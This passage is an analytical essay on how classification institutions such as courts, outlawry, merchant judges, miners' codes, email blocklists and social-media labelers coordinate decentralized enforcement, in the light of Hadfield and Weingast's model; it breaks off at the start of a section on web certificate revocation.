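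Historians disagree about how predictable Athenian juries were. In *Law and Justice in the Courts of Classical Athens* (2006), Adriaan Lanni argues that most juries weighed everything about a dispute, including the parties' characters, and that this made their verdicts hard to predict. Edward Harris, in *The Rule of Law in Action in Democratic Athens* (2013), thinks jurors took their oath to follow the laws more seriously than Lanni suggests. Juries did not give the reasons that Hadfield and Weingast's weavers would want, so someone planning an unusual business could learn who had won earlier cases but not why.

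### How much did Athens rely on officials?

Athens had some public force. A board called the Eleven ran the prison and carried out executions, and market officials could impose fines. In the fifth century the city bought about 300 Scythian archers, slaves who kept order at public meetings. They did not investigate crimes or collect what losers owed in private suits. They disappear from the record in the early fourth century, but the courts kept working. Harris puts much more weight on officials who could fine and arrest people, and he is probably right that serious crime was not left to neighbors alone.

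Athenian law made some allowance for weak and poor citizens. Demosthenes explained that a strong man could arrest a thief himself, but risked a 1,000-drachma fine if he failed to prove his case. A weaker man could bring officials to make the arrest, and a poor man could go to an arbitrator without risking the fine. Pay for jury service also let poor citizens help decide cases. But a woman needed a male guardian to act for her in court, and a slave could not sue at all. Any citizen could prosecute someone for outrageous abuse of a slave, but the slave depended on a citizen choosing to do so. The slave's position resembles that of the peasant whose help nobody needs in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

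Athens is consistent with the model but doesn't clearly demonstrate it. Hadfield and Weingast count punishment by a lone victim as decentralized enforcement, but their model is about collective punishment. Demosthenes mostly acted alone, and his best weapon against Onetor was a debt to the state. Its force depended partly on other citizens, who could prosecute a state debtor for speaking in the Assembly or otherwise using the rights he had lost. But we can't tell from the speeches whether they did so to maintain deterrence, as the weavers do, or because they hated the man.

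### Iceland's courts

Norse settlers began arriving in Iceland around 870 and founded a national assembly, the Althing, in about 930. For more than three centuries, Iceland had no king, army or police. In *Viking Age Iceland*, Byock (2021) argues that the farmers kept collective control of coercive power by avoiding permanent executive institutions. Chieftains led groups of farmers, but a farmer could change chieftains. Byock adds that farmers, who would suffer most if a dispute turned violent, could press their chieftains to compromise.

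The chief legal official was the lawspeaker, who served for three years. According to *A Land Without Lords*, he recited a third of the law from memory each year. People at the Althing heard the law together, which helped make it common knowledge.

Icelanders began writing down their laws in the twelfth century, and the surviving collection is known as *Grágás*, or "Grey Goose." It includes a rule meant to give each question one answer when law books disagreed. The bishops' copies prevailed over all others. If the bishops' copies also disagreed, the one with the fuller passage prevailed, and if the passages were equally full, the copy at Skálholt did.

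Four courts at the Althing, one for each quarter of the country, heard most important cases. Chieftains named the judges, but each judge's court was chosen by lot, and the parties could object to judges they thought unfair. Each court had 36 judges, and as few as six could block a verdict. Until about 1005, such a deadlock left everyone without a ruling to act on. The Icelanders then added a Fifth Court, which decided by simple majority.

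### Outlawry

An Icelandic court could order compensation, but its most powerful sentence was outlawry. An outlaw lost legal protection, so anyone could kill him without repercussions, according to *Law*, the University of Göttingen's glossary of Icelandic legal terms. A lesser outlaw had to spend three years abroad, while full outlawry lasted for life. Both sentences included loss of property. *Grágás* made it an offence to feed, shelter or transport a full outlaw. An outlaw could reduce his sentence by killing other outlaws.

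In *Collective Punishment*, a working paper, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) argue that legal institutions support decentralized enforcement by reducing ambiguity and solving incentive problems. Outlawry did both. Suppose a farmer wants to hire a strong worker who arrives in autumn. If the worker's enemies say he is a murderer, the farmer may not believe them. If the Althing has outlawed the man, the farmer knows his status, knows that the neighbors know it too, and could be prosecuted for hiring him. Few people could survive an Icelandic winter without shelter.

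This farmer turns the outlaw away partly because helping him is an offence, whereas the weaver faces no penalty for skipping a boycott. The threat of punishment works only if someone will prosecute a farmer who helps, so it depends on further private enforcement, much as each constable's obedience depends on what she expects from the others. *Enforcement and the Concept of Law* discusses the argument that such exclusion counts as legal enforcement even though the courts use no force themselves.

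*Hrafnkel's Saga* describes how such a case might go. Hrafnkel, a chieftain, kills a shepherd for riding a sacred horse. The shepherd's father, a poor man, transfers his claim to his nephew Sam. At the Althing, Sam can find no chieftain willing to help him until two brothers from the other side of the country bring their followers. The crowd keeps Hrafnkel from reaching the court to defend himself, and the judges outlaw him. Two weeks after the assembly, Sam and his allies surprise Hrafnkel at home and hold the court that confiscates an outlaw's property. Sam spares Hrafnkel's life but takes his farm and chieftaincy. Six years later, Hrafnkel kills Sam's brother and takes everything back, and the two brothers who had helped Sam refuse to fight for him again.

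In the yarn town, the dyer rules first and the weavers act on her ruling. Sam, by contrast, had to assemble his supporters before the court would rule for him. The judgment gave them a lawful reason to attack Hrafnkel, but it didn't bring him any new supporters.

The saga is probably largely fiction, and its author wrote about three centuries after the events. William Ian Miller's *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990) uses the sagas as evidence of how Icelanders usually handled disputes, even where particular events may be invented. Walgenbach's *Excommunication and outlawry in the legal world of medieval Iceland* argues that Church rules on excommunication shaped outlawry, so the surviving laws may also be a poor guide to practice before Iceland became Christian in about 1000.

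In *Law without the State*, Hadfield and Weingast reinterpret Iceland as a place where law coordinated decentralized collective punishment. This seems right about the coordination, provided that people behaved roughly as the laws and sagas describe, because outlawry could work only if a public ruling changed how third parties treated the outlaw. The sources give much less support to their model's explanation of why third parties would take part, and show that they often didn't. In the sagas, the outlaw Gisli survives for 13 years and Grettir for about 19, both with illegal help from others.

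### Buying help from the powerful

In *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), the economist David Friedman argued that transferable claims protected the weak. A poor man who could not force a killer to pay compensation could sell or give his claim to someone who could. The killer then faced a stronger opponent, and the victim's family got something. Transferable claims also gave a third party a selfish reason to enforce the law. That reason is simpler than the weavers' and does not require many people to act together.

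But the poor man had to find a buyer for his claim. Byock points out that chieftains had no obligation to act for their supporters, and Danny Reviews' *Medieval Iceland* (1999) notes that they could use their role as advocates to win concessions. In *Eyrbyggja Saga*, a freed slave named Ulfar signs over his property to the chieftain Arnkell in return for protection. This angers the men who expected to inherit it, and after Ulfar's death they join another chieftain in killing Arnkell. Ambitious chieftains could therefore provoke resistance.

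Arnkell's heirs were women, and their lawsuit achieved little beyond sending one of the killers abroad for three years. According to the saga, the country's leaders then decided that women and boys under sixteen could no longer prosecute killings. Slaves, while Iceland still had them, depended on their owners, and the poorest free people had to join someone else's household. A census in the 1090s counted only about 4,500 farmers with enough property to owe assembly dues, in a population of perhaps 50,000.

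The same problem appears in international trade law. Pavel (2021) argues in *The Rule of Law and the Limits of Anarchy* that legal systems based on consent cannot guarantee equality before the law or access to remedies. She cites a finding that 95 of the World Trade Organization's 120 members outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had never filed a complaint, probably because they lacked money and expertise. Icelandic courts did not need a defendant's consent, so her argument does not apply to them directly. But in Iceland, too, a right to sue was worth little to someone who could not afford the support needed to exercise it.

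Most disputes never reached a judgment that someone had to enforce. *Making and Using the Law in the North, c. 900-1350* (2008) concludes that Icelanders mainly settled conflicts by negotiation, and Miller describes arbitration and revenge as alternatives to a lawsuit. The courts may still have mattered in these cases, because a man who expected to be outlawed had good reason to settle. But he had equally good reason to settle if his opponent had more armed men, and we can seldom tell the two motives apart in a saga.

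### Civil war and submission to Norway

The Althing limited the number of chieftaincies to 39 in about 965. Byock notes that several men could share a chieftaincy, but one man could also acquire more than one. By the early thirteenth century a handful of families held most of them. Their wars lasted for decades, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler.

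Friedman replies that the violence was less extreme than it sounds. He estimated that the per capita rate of killing during more than fifty years of civil war was about the same as the United States murder rate in the 1970s. His count relies on sagas, which may omit some deaths of lower-status people. Geloso and Leeson (2020), in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, compared heights, wages and population growth and found no sign that people in medieval European territories with governments lived better than Icelanders. Their finding reasonably answers the claim that the lack of a government made Iceland poor, but it doesn't explain why Iceland's legal order broke down.

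One possible explanation for the breakdown comes from Hadfield and Weingast's model. When power was spread among dozens of chieftains, each needed allies from outside his own following, and a court ruling could help him attract them. A family that controlled a whole region could punish its enemies without outside help and ignore rulings against itself. *Institutional evolution in the Icelandic Commonwealth* (1993) attributes the breakdown partly to rent-seeking, the use of political power to take wealth from others. For example, a tithe introduced in the 1090s gave a steady income to chieftains who owned churches. The two explanations are compatible, since the tithe could have paid for the armed men who made allies unnecessary.

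The king brought in royal judges, but they may not have taken over all the work of keeping order. *Making and Using the Law in the North* suggests that the *hreppr*, a local community of farmers, became responsible for resolving conflicts.

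## Did merchants and miners need a common classifier, or only shared information?

Medieval merchants often needed only shared information. A buyer who ran off without paying had plainly done wrong, but his next partner might not have heard about it. Gold miners in California had more need of a common classifier. Everyone in a camp could see that a man had left his claim for four days, but they needed a rule to decide whether he had lost it. Hadfield and Weingast draw on research about both groups when they argue that law can exist without a state. Historians have since disputed much of that research, and courts seem to have played a larger part in enforcement than the best-known accounts suggested.

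### A judge who keeps records

A merchant who trades with the same partner every month has an obvious reason to be honest. Milgrom, North and Weingast asked in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990) what could keep merchants honest if they never met the same partner twice. If everybody knows who cheated in the last trade, the cheater's next partner can punish him, and merchants who trade often enough will stay honest. But if merchants know nothing about a new partner's past, the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat.

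Their solution is a judge who keeps records but has no police. Each trade goes through the following steps.

1. Each trader may pay the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. They trade, and each chooses whether to be honest or to cheat.
3. A cheated trader may pay to appeal, but only if he made the inquiry in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
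5. The cheater pays or refuses.
6. The judge permanently records any refusal.

Nobody will trade with a merchant who has an unpaid judgment against him, so refusing to pay costs him all his future profits. Suppose an honest trade earns each merchant 10, cheating an honest partner earns 30, and an inquiry costs 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, as in the yarn town, the right to go on trading is worth 72. The judgment must cost the cheater between 20 and 72. If it cost less than 20, he would gain by cheating and paying up. If it cost more than 72, he would refuse to pay, and a victim who expected this would not appeal. The damages must also cover the victim's cost of appealing. If merchants traded so rarely that the discount factor was 0.7, the right to trade would be worth only about 19, so a cheater would refuse to pay any judgment large enough to deter cheating.

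Checking on a partner mainly helps to protect other people, but a merchant who skips the inquiry cannot appeal, so his partner will cheat him. He therefore pays for the inquiry to protect himself, and learns from it whom to boycott. He loses nothing by boycotting a man with an unpaid judgment, because he expects that man to cheat him anyway. Boycotting is harder for the weaver in the yarn town, who gives up a week of profitable trade.

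The judge might also be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants can refuse to bribe a judge who threatens to report a made-up unpaid judgment, if they expect that paying once would lead to endless demands. Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop him from taking bribes to hide a real unpaid judgment.

### Seeing an act and judging it

In this model, everyone agrees on what cheating is, and the judge always correctly determines whether it happened. A perfect witness who reported every trade without judging it could do the same job. But Milgrom and colleagues point out that a list of unpaid judgments is easier to share than everyone's full history.

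Hadfield and Weingast's weavers would not need such a witness, because they already see every delivery and lack only a shared view of which ones are breaches. Each model therefore leaves out the problem that the other solves.

Real merchants could easily have both problems. If a buyer complains that his wool arrived damp, other merchants may not know how damp it was or how much dampness a buyer should accept. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that honest merchants have disputes, and they describe how merchants developed new rules for agents, credit and insurance, but their model doesn't include good-faith disagreements.

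Even in their model, the information merchants share consists of rulings. A merchant who inquires learns that his partner has an unpaid judgment, but not what the partner did. If people could disagree about what counted as cheating, the merchant would also have to trust the judge's view of it.

### Who ran the fairs?

Milgrom and colleagues based their model partly on the Champagne fairs, which dominated European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. They also believed that a commercial code, the "law merchant," gave merchants uniform standards in many places and governed most European trade by the end of the eleventh century.

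Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. A column by Ogilvie, reposted as Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), adds that the fairs had no private judges and that a dedicated public court sat at each one. Milgrom and colleagues allowed that the judge in their model might be a local official, so public courts alone do not contradict it. But the model does require a judge who cannot reach a merchant once he has gone home, and by the late thirteenth century the wardens of the fairs could put pressure on a defaulter through his own town's officials, by banning all the town's merchants if those officials failed to make him pay.

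Legal historians have also attacked the idea of a uniform law merchant. Stephen Sachs, in *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2006), studied the records of a fair court in eastern England that belonged to an abbot and was run by his officials. Sachs found little sign of an independent code that merchants shared across Europe. Emily Kadens, in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012), argues that some types of contract spread widely but that merchants' customs mostly stayed local.

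Their evidence counts against a single European code, but merchants may still have needed a classifier. A wool buyer at St Ives had to know what the court there would call a breach, and a local court could tell him. The lack of a common code also limits the value of shared records, since an unpaid judgment from one fair is harder to interpret at another with different rules. Milgrom and colleagues considered their model's incomplete account of trade outside a single center a weakness.

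### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could lie about the sale price. Many of the traders' letters survive in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded papers.

The economist Avner Greif argued in 1989 and 1993 that these merchants formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents and all refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. In one of his cases, from about 1055, an agent in Jerusalem was accused of embezzling money, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the victim. Greif also argued that joining a boycott was in each merchant's own interest. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose by cheating again, so an employer would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Klein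 (2008), in *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?*, calls Greif's account a perfect example of order without law.

Merchants could use letters to spread the news that an agent had stolen money, but not to settle whether an agent who held on to pepper while its price fell had been dishonest or just unlucky. Greif thought the traders had customary rules for situations that a merchant's instructions did not cover. He did not trace these rules to any particular body, so in Hadfield and Weingast's terms they were custom and not law.

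Edwards and Ogilvie reexamined Greif's examples in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* and concluded that none of them showed that a coalition existed. They found that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents, although some also relied on a network of trusted associates. Greif replied to an earlier version of their paper in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), arguing that courts played only a marginal part in long-distance trade and that many of the legal actions they cited were unrelated to it. Some, for instance, came from procedures that were compulsory when a trader died.

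The two sides later moved somewhat closer. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif quotes his critics as saying that the traders combined reputation with legal mechanisms, and he agrees that both generally matter. But in *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) still holds that shared reputation was particularly important to the Maghribis, while merchants in Genoa relied more on courts and on their own experience with each agent.

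On Greif's account, the traders enforced their rules mostly through news and custom. According to Edwards and Ogilvie, they had courts that could classify conduct, though some of those courts were also backed by a state. Neither account provides a clear example of a body that, like the dyer, only classifies conduct.

### How miners made rules

James Marshall found gold in California in January 1848. Less than three weeks later, the American military commander, who apparently had not heard the news, abolished Mexican mining law and put nothing in its place. Congress passed no mining statute until 1866.

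At first, miners had no property rights at the richest sites. *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (McDowell 2012) describes a miner who struck gold while digging a hole for a tent pole and soon had about forty picks at work around him. Elsewhere, a miner could keep his hole while he worked it, and he left his tools there to show he was coming back. McDowell compares this to leaving a coat on an armchair in a busy coffee shop.

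Miners then began to hold meetings and write codes for their districts. In *Gold Rush Legacy*, Clay and Wright (2012) counted the rules in 52 codes from 1850 to 1852.

| Rule | Codes that included it |
|---|---|
| Size of a claim | 52 |
| Number of claims one miner could hold | 47 |
| Work required to keep a claim | 42 |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 24 |
| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |
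| Definition of abandonment | 4 |

The first codes typically allowed a miner a square claim 10 to 15 feet on a side. If he stopped work for three days, or five in some districts, anyone without a claim could lawfully take it, a practice miners called claim jumping. According to *Stephen J. Field and Public Land Law Development in California*, miners limited claims because early prospectors had tried to control huge areas and rent them out. Clay and Wright add that men without claims could usually vote at the meetings and were unlikely to support rules that let the first arrivals keep everything.

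Like the dyer, but unlike the Awá arrow makers, miners could also change their rules deliberately, which they did at meetings. In December 1850, the Gold Mountain district let miners leave their claims idle until April. A year later, under the district's revised code, miners lost any claim they had not recorded by October 1851. The code also specified the size of the stake they had to use.

Researchers disagree about where the rules came from. *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions* (Zerbe and Anderson, 2001) argues that shared American ideas, such as equality and reward for work, were focal points that helped miners agree. McDowell replies that eastern property law also seemed fair to Americans, yet it let owners leave land unused. She finds similar small, temporary claims in recent gold rushes in Brazil and Benin, and concludes that geology matters more than culture. She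 also thinks the custom came before the meetings. If so, the codes mainly made the custom more exact. Miners already agreed that a man could lose his claim by staying away too long, but they could still argue about how long he could be away.

### Who judged, and who enforced?

Some early camps chose an alcalde, a type of official from Mexican California. *California Without Law* (2023) describes the alcalde as a judge, legislator and executive combined. Other camps used arbitrators, juries of miners or a vote of the whole meeting. After California became a state in 1850, its courts applied the miners' customs. In *Morton v. Solambo Copper Mining Co* (1864), the district had no written mining laws, so its customs had to be proved at trial.

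Few codes defined abandonment, so judges had to decide what counted as work and whether illness or a lack of water excused a miner who had stopped. *Order Without Law?*, an earlier article by Clay and Wright, describes chronic insecurity and litigation, which it attributes to the codes paying as much attention to the rights of claim jumpers as to those of claim holders.

It is less clear why California miners respected claims when no officer was nearby. McDowell thinks an idea from the anthropologist David Cleary, who lived among Brazilian gold miners in the 1980s, could help explain it. Cleary suggested that if a man took a claim by force, laborers would not work for him, shops would not give him credit, and his neighbors would not lend him fuel. This would be collective punishment much like the weavers' boycott, but McDowell notes that nobody can verify Cleary's suggestion even for Brazil.

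### Violence and exclusion

Limbaugh (2022) notes in *Mining Camp Democracy* that traditional accounts, such as Charles Shinn's 1885 history, presented the camps as places where democratic values flourished. Americans seldom fought one another over claims, but McDowell reports that they used force to drive out other ethnic groups. In 1848, for example, after a Mexican made a rich find, four American volunteers dug in from each side until they forced him out.

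The new state of California also acted against foreign miners, imposing a tax of $20 a month on them in April 1850. It repealed the tax the next year and brought it back at a lower rate in 1852. FEE, a libertarian organization that generally defends miners' law, accepts that many camps barred Chinese miners, though it says Chinese miners secured their own camps in many areas.

Native Californians fared worst. In August 1848, the military commander estimated that they made up more than half of the roughly 4,000 people working in the gold district, but within a few years newcomers had driven most of them out. Benjamin Madley's *An American Genocide* (2016) documents killings of Native people by miners, militias and soldiers. An 1850 state law prevented courts from convicting a white person on Native testimony, and in 1854 the state supreme court extended the ban to Chinese witnesses. Many victims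 therefore had little hope of a ruling, even when the wrong was obvious.

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the rulings can leave someone like C, the peasant, unprotected because nobody needs her help. The gold fields were worse, because miners who cooperated to protect one another's claims could also use that cooperation to expel people, and some wrote the exclusion into their codes.

### Which disputes needed a ruling?

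A perfect witness would have settled some of these disputes but not others.

| Dispute | What other people might not know | What they might disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| A merchant leaves a fair without paying | That he owes money | Very little |
| An agent lies about a sale price | The real price | Very little |
| A buyer rejects damp wool | How damp it was | How much dampness is acceptable |
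| An agent holds pepper while its price falls | What he knew at the time | Whether he should have sold it |
| A miner leaves his claim for four days | Perhaps why he left | Whether he has lost the claim |

Distance explains much of the difference. Merchants on opposite sides of the Mediterranean often lacked basic facts, while miners who worked a few feet apart could see most of what mattered. But as merchants' business became more complicated, they also had more to disagree about, since an insurance contract can be disputed in more ways than a simple debt.

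The gold fields therefore come closer to the problem that Hadfield and Weingast describe, but it is hard to tell how much the written codes helped. Cleary's Brazilian miners had no written codes, yet they rarely disputed who owned a claim. They often quarreled over boundaries, but so did the Californians, who had codes. Comparing Californian camps that wrote codes with camps that did not would be more informative, but camps that wrote nothing down left historians much less to study.

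## What happens when independent servers enforce a shared blocklist?

When independent mail servers enforce a shared blocklist, a listing can cut a sender off from many of its recipients, even though the list's publisher blocks nothing itself. Spamhaus, which publishes the most widely used email blocklists, is therefore a classification institution much like the dyer in the yarn town. But mail servers have a simpler reason than the weavers to act on its listings, because refusing spam helps the server that refuses it, whatever other servers do.

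### How a server consults a list

A machine that delivers email reveals its numerical internet address (IP address) to the receiving server. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) explains how the server can check that address against a list through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which normally turns names into numerical addresses. Suppose the sending machine's address is 192.0.2.99.

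1. The receiving server reverses the order of the four numbers, adds the name of the list, and looks up the result in the directory.
2. If the list does not include the address, the reply is that no such name exists.
3. If the list includes it, the reply is a code, usually 127.0.0.2. Some lists use several codes for different categories, such as spam sources and machines infected with malware.
4. The server can also fetch a short text giving the reason for the listing, which it often passes on to the sender.

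The server's operator decides in advance what to do about a listing. Many servers reject the message immediately. Others count the listing toward a spam score, and some delay suspicious mail.

Two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started the first such list in 1997, recording addresses that had sent them spam or done other things they found objectionable. They first distributed it to networks that wanted to block all traffic from those addresses. A version that used the DNS soon became more popular because it suited people who only wanted to block email. Competitors followed, including Spamhaus, which has compiled lists for over 25 years, according to its *Blocklists*. In a 2025 message to other network operators, Levine wrote that hundreds of lists now exist but only a handful have many users, with Spamhaus clearly in the lead.

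*HADES Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 190 million bounce messages that a large Chinese email provider received over 15 months and found 307,244 domains that rejected mail because of a blocklist. Over 90 percent of these domains used Spamhaus, and about 95 percent relied on only one list. They included 53 of the 100 domains that received the most mail, and all 53 used Spamhaus. The true number of domains using blocklists is probably higher, because some bounce messages don't include the reason for the rejection.

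Enforcement is less decentralized than these figures suggest. Microsoft's Outlook service handled the mail for about 60 percent of the domains, so one company's policy may account for most of them.

### Why servers take part

A mail server gives up little by enforcing a shared blocklist, whereas a weaver who joins a boycott loses a week's trade. Each lookup takes a fraction of a second, and the server can store the answer for the next message from the same address. Spamhaus charges only heavy users, and most of the mail the server refuses is mail that nobody wanted.

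Enforcing a blocklist causes problems for an operator when a listed sender also sends mail that people want. Customers will probably blame their provider if it alone rejects a bank's messages, but they are more likely to blame the bank if most providers reject them. In such cases an operator has some reason to prefer the list that everybody else uses, which is closer to Hadfield and Weingast's model.

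A listing can also change what senders do. Twilio sends email for other businesses. According to its *blocklist provider insights*, it contacts customers whom Spamhaus has listed and works with them to improve their sending practices, partly because a listing can affect delivery to Yahoo, Microsoft and other large providers. A professional spammer has less to lose, because a new address can cost less than a cent to rent, according to Li and colleagues.

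Spamhaus's main list starts with one address but may expand to a block of 256 or more if abuse from a network continues (Levine, 2021, *IP reputation lookup (prefix not single IP)*). This gives the network's owner a reason to expel spammers, but it also punishes other customers with nearby addresses.

### How often are the lists wrong?

Li and colleagues got 14 of the 29 blocklist providers they studied to list their own harmless test servers. The first listing took three minutes, and none took longer than a day. The servers generally stayed listed for 7 to 30 days before the providers removed them automatically. The researchers also tracked mail servers that popular domains used, and found that up to 77 percent had been on a blocklist at some time. Some of those listings may have been justified, because a respectable company's server can carry a customer's spam.

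Shared addresses cause another kind of error. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, studied 151 public lists covering spam and other attacks. About 60 percent of the lists included at least one address that several people were using at once, and about 53 percent included addresses that pass from one user to another, often within a day. A single listing could affect at least 78 legitimate users for as long as 44 days, the full length of the longer observation period. The researchers could detect simultaneous sharing only among users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, so they probably missed many cases.

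The lists also differ in what they include. Intra2net's *Results for pbl.spamhaus.org* covers a Spamhaus list of addresses that should not be sending mail directly, such as those of home internet users. It compares this list with those of other providers in the fall of 2025 and reports overlaps of 66 to 80 percent with four of them. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) tested free lists of dangerous domains on a week of real internet traffic, and two of them had no matches in common. An operator's choice of list can therefore matter a great deal, although low overlap does not prove that either list is wrong, because publishers look for different threats and see different parts of the internet.

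### Getting off a list, and lists that fail

Most email blocklists remove addresses automatically after a while, and many accept requests for earlier removal. Li and colleagues found six providers that made early removal difficult. Three charged for it, up to $500 in one case. A fourth refused to remove an address that was still on any of 14 other lists. A fifth accepted requests only from the listed address, which excluded businesses that rent space on somebody else's mail server.

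Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) summarizes recommendations that people who run lists publish their criteria for listing and removal and respond quickly to requests, and that mail operators avoid lists that charge for removal. A removal fee gives the publisher a financial reason to list people.

Levine defends some secrecy about the criteria. If a publisher announced that it would list any sender with 5 percent bad traffic, a spammer could add enough harmless messages to stay just under the limit. "So the rules have to be opaque," he concludes. A publisher can still tell senders not to send bulk mail to people who never asked for it, without revealing its exact thresholds.

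Some lists have failed by reporting every address on the internet as listed. Levine's 2010 document describes operators who closed a list this way, so any server still using it could reject all its mail. In another case, the same thing happened because somebody bought the abandoned domain name of a list and set it to answer every lookup with a website's address, and mail servers treat any address in the reply as a listing. To catch such failures, a server can regularly look up one test address that should always be on the list and another that never should.

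Even a working blocklist can lead a server to treat all its incoming mail as spam. Spamhaus' *Your email has bounced back from the recipient* warns that servers that exceed the free query limit receive error codes, which a badly configured server may read as listings.

### e360 sues the classifier

In 2006, e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Chicago, sued Spamhaus for repeatedly putting its addresses on its blocklist. Justia's *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project* (2011) lists the claims as defamation and interference with e360's existing contracts and future business. e360 sought damages from Spamhaus even though internet providers had done the blocking.

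The case went badly for Spamhaus at first, for reasons that had little to do with blocklists. CircleID's *Spamhaus Appeal* recounts that Spamhaus's lawyers withdrew mid-hearing and the judge then ruled for e360 by default. He awarded e360 the full $11,715,000 it claimed and ordered Spamhaus to stop listing the company. In 2007 an appeals court upheld the default but canceled the order and the award, because a sworn statement from e360's side was not enough evidence of its losses. The trial judge then reduced the damages to $27,002. On a second appeal, the Seventh Circuit cut them to three dollars in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011).

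Techdirt's *e360's $11 Million Win Against Spamhaus… Now Reduced To Just $3* (2011) argues that a spam list is an opinion, not a statement of fact. This answers the charge of defamation well, but may not answer the charge of interfering with e360's business. The courts never had to rule on the argument. Leyden, in *court junks 11m judgment against spamhaus*, pointed out that the default judgment would make it hard for Spamhaus even to argue that it had been right to list e360.

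Spamhaus was therefore formally liable for the effects of other people's blocking, but only because it had stopped defending itself. The dispute did not settle whether a body that only classifies would be liable after a full trial. It also suggests that a seller who could not stop the weavers' boycott might still sue the dyer, a risk that the yarn town model omits.

### Mastodon servers that block each other

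Mastodon is software for running a social network, and thousands of independent servers use it to exchange posts. A server's moderators cannot remove posts from another server, but they can block that server entirely. Some import shared lists of servers to block.

*Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 20 percent published the list of servers they blocked, and fewer than half of those gave reasons. Spam was the most common reason, followed by harassment and automated accounts.

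The researchers also compared five shared lists. One included servers that at least 15 of 27 chosen sources had blocked, but its author did not name the sources. Another required agreement from 51 percent of its sources, followed by a manual review. Meeting such a threshold doesn't necessarily show independent agreement. If some sources copied their blocks from each other, 15 blocks might represent only a few separate judgments. Some publishers documented evidence for their decisions, while others disclosed little about how they made them. Two acknowledged a bias toward English-language sources or the views of richer countries.

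Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 people, nearly all of them moderators. One feared that hostile users could use mass complaints to get queer people and other minorities blocked, which the interviewee had seen happen on larger platforms. Two wanted to block very large servers that they thought were badly moderated, but doing so would have cut their own users off from a huge number of people. Their choice was much more like the weaver's than a mail operator's usually is.

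### Labels on Bluesky

Bluesky, another social network, lets anyone run a labeling service that attaches labels such as "spam" or "spoiler" to posts and accounts. Users choose which independent services to subscribe to, and whether the app hides a labeled post, shows a warning or does nothing. They cannot unsubscribe from the company's official service, which can also remove posts and accounts from the network.

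*Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) reports that 36 labeling services on Bluesky had labeled about 3.2 million items by May 2024. Only 3.2 percent had labels from more than one service, and just nine items had the same label from different services. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because services could be looking for different things. One popular service labeled images without descriptions, another labeled screenshots, and a third warned about spoilers for a video game. Services could also use different words for the same thing.

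In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the official service's labels from 2025. They checked 1,000 labeled posts and agreed with about 84 percent of the labels. But in a random sample of 1,000 posts, the service had labeled only 22 percent of those they considered harmful. The service took a median of 7.1 seconds to apply the "porn" label and 8.4 days to apply "rude," by which time most of the post's eventual viewers had probably seen it.

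### Does there have to be one list?

The three systems place different demands on whoever enforces the rulings.

| | Email | Mastodon | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets classified | Sending addresses and domains | Whole servers | Mostly individual posts |
| Who decides whether to enforce | Mail operators | Each server's moderators | The company for removals, users for most other labels |
| Main cost of enforcing | Losing some wanted mail | Losing contact with a whole community | Missing some posts |
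| Choice of classifier | Many lists, but Spamhaus dominates | Several shared lists, or none | One compulsory service and many optional ones |

Email blocklists are strongest on clarity, at least for the servers that enforce them. A mail server can look up whether a sender is listed, while a weaver has to predict how the dyer will rule. Two servers that consult the same list will normally get the same answer, and neither needs to understand the publisher's reasoning. Senders do need to understand it to stay off the list, but the rules are often vague, and whether a sender gets a hearing depends on the publisher. No higher body settles disagreements between lists.

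In practice, blocklists also affect large and small senders differently. An operator who blocked a large email provider by mistake would hear from angry customers within minutes and have good reason to override the listing or switch lists. A small business blocked by mistake might have to wait for automatic removal. Large Mastodon servers have similar protection, because a server that blocks one cuts its own users off from many people.

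Hadfield and Weingast argue that people who punish together need a single answer to each case. Email can still manage with several blocklists because each operator gains from blocking spam even if no one else does, and because the lists only forbid things. A sender can satisfy two lists by avoiding whatever either forbids. Two registries that awarded the same gold claim to different miners would cause much more trouble, since nobody could respect both.

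Enough servers must still reject a sender's mail to change its behavior. Suppose a marketer saves 30 by mailing people who have asked it to stop, and would lose 20 if every server using one small list rejected its mail. The marketer would ignore that list. If a second list of the same size, with different users, also covered this practice, the marketer would lose 40 and have a reason to stop. A few small lists that cover the same main offenses can therefore deter senders as a single larger list would.

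Most servers have settled on Spamhaus, so its decisions have great influence and its mistakes do more harm. Few of these servers consult a second list that might show a sender was listed by mistake.

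## Why did revoked web certificates go unenforced, and what changed?

Revocations of web certificates were clear but went unenforced, mainly because the information did not reliably reach browsers in time. A browser that refused to open a site whenever it could not check for a revocation would have looked broken to its users. In 2025 Firefox began keeping a compressed list of revoked certificates on each user's computer, which lets it reject them without waiting for a response from a server.

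### What a certificate does

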